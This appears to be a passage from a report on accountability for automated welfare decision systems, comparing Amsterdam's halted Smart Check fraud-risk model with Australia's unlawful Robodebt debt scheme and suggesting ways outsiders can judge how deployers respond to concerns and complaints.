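The office may not need four weeks, either. If the tool is working normally, about 14 of the 150 weekly decisions on self-employed applicants would be wrong, compared with about 64 if it has the fault. An expert who re-examined a random 20 of these decisions would expect to find about two errors without the fault and nine with it. Finding five or more would raise the chance that the agency is right from 20% to almost 90%, and finding fewer would lower it to about 1%. The check would take ten hours. A vague complaint, or one about a rare fault, would take much longer to test.

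### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated, and the city hoped a model would select fewer people and more of the right ones. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The stated aim was to spare applicants from having to repay money later, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

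*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on Openresearch.amsterdam, gives the city's account of what followed. In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the problem. In its letter, it put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The model also looked for honest mistakes, so the city hoped to find more than this 3%, but the Participation Council's main point was that finding such applications did not justify the intrusion.

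The team removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and continued the project. This addressed the Participation Council's concern about discriminatory variables, but not its view that the city should not run the experiment at all. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The elected city councillors, who had the mandate to answer the objection, learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the journalists that the city council was "being informed" and had no vote.

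While testing the model in 2022, the city also checked its own caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model's first version had the opposite bias. The city then corrected the model for nationality and began the live pilot.

The Algorithm Register dates that pilot to April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam to April to August, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August. The accounts also differ on whether staff screened the same applications as the model or the model replaced staff. Both differences would make sense if the city ran the model alongside staff on a limited set of applications in the spring, then relied on it for all applications from June, but no account confirms this.

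The accounts of the results also conflict. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives (people wrongly flagged), while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that biases persisted and that the model was no more effective than caseworkers. Lighthouse's detailed analysis found the rise in investigations and the new biases described earlier, and also that the share of investigations that were justified had barely changed. The journalists' account of effectiveness is easier to check because they published their data and code, though the city calculated the totals for them.

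On bias, both descriptions could fit the same numbers. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the 800 women and 108 of the 800 men. Those figures match the 22% gap that Lighthouse reported and roughly match the rate of wrong flags in the earlier test. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The result was reason for concern, but the pilot was too small to establish whether the model was biased.

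Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That estimate was reasonable, because the city would have needed about 4,400 applications, or roughly 8 to 14 months at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. Lighthouse also thinks the city could easily have reduced the excess investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. But more live testing would have put more people under investigation, and the city could have tested the model on past applications instead.

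The team also argued that stopping would not remove bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to a process its own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. The comparison with caseworkers is a good reason to correct the old process as well, but by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

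Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more testing could not save the project. Correcting the model for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain districts, and each smaller group would be harder to check. He also argued that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. IJmker asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to meet residents in person. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

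In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. Two published dates are probably mistakes. Lighthouse's project page puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's own analysis gives November 2023. According to the city's account, councillors received the final evaluation in February 2023, before the pilot had begun.

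The city's decision to stop after a small pilot was defensible, but it came 20 months after the Participation Council's advice, and the alderman based it on the bias result. If the pilot had shown less bias, the project might have continued with the objection to its purpose still unanswered. No pilot could have met a standard of certainty, but the team could have passed or failed a stage gate that set the largest acceptable gap between groups.

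### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years despite concerns about it. It used fixed rules, not AI, to look for benefit recipients who had earned more than they declared. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the income in their tax records evenly across the fortnights it covered.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits while earning nothing. If the system spread the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, the person would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. The government would then demand repayment of money the person had been entitled to.

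The department's own pilot had shown the problem. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the finding that about 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts. Managers went ahead, measuring success by the number of reviews and the savings.

People had difficulty objecting to their debts. For some periods the department sent letters with no phone number, and the letters did not explain how it had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People had to find payslips that could be five years old. Those still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began taking the money from their payments.

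A department employee also raised concerns, telling a journalist in January 2017 that the system was producing incorrect debts. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing of the claim, without investigating it, and none of his comments addressed the incorrect debts. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The inquiry found that these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but not to a substantive review of the scheme.

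On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government, citing the inquiry, said the tribunal had found income averaging wrong in 424 cases. Carney put the number at 220 rulings in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), but the two counts may include different kinds of ruling.

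By either count, the department lost often enough to know that its method was in doubt, but it neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The inquiry concluded that officials "felt free to reject the reasoning", The Canberra Times reports. An appeal would have moved the argument from private first-level hearings to a public one. The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling, and told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions each year, according to The New Daily (2023). They did not need to read every decision closely, because a clerk could have marked any that rejected the method itself, rather than the facts of one person's case, and sent it to a senior lawyer.

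Outside oversight did not help because two departments misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. According to The New Daily, the inquiry also found that the scheme would probably have ended if another minister, Christian Porter, had promptly asked for legal advice early that year.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first decision, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* says the government had by then raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 of them.

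Several of the inquiry's recommendations would suit any deployer. The department should have a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and the tribunal should publish them. Managers should have a process for reviewing and responding to concerns from frontline staff. Officials should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, which would make it harder to ignore unwelcome advice by leaving it in draft.

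### Signs of a poor response

One way to start judging a deployer is to ask what happens when a group it consulted says no. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on the Smart Check pilot but could not stop or delay it. Giving such a group a veto has drawbacks, because its members are unelected and may not speak for every applicant. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check. A compromise is to let the group force a public vote by the elected council before anyone's application goes through the system. The benefits office could hold that vote during the silent trial, when waiting harms no applicant.

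An outsider can also check refunds by taking the last ten complaints that the deployer upheld and asking for records of the search for similar cases that followed each one. In the earlier example, only 15 of the 300 people wrongly investigated each week complained, so apologising to those 15 would leave 285 with no correction. A deployer that settles each complaint separately can reliably reply on time without ever repairing the system.

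The deployer should also publish an answer to each serious concern, including those it rejected. The answer should include the concern in the complainants' own terms, the evidence, the decision, the name of the person who made it, and a date for reviewing it. Amsterdam debated Smart Check in public and released its data to journalists, which is far more than most deployers do. Yet the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff. It lists Smart Check as "out of use" without giving the pilot's results or the reason the city stopped.
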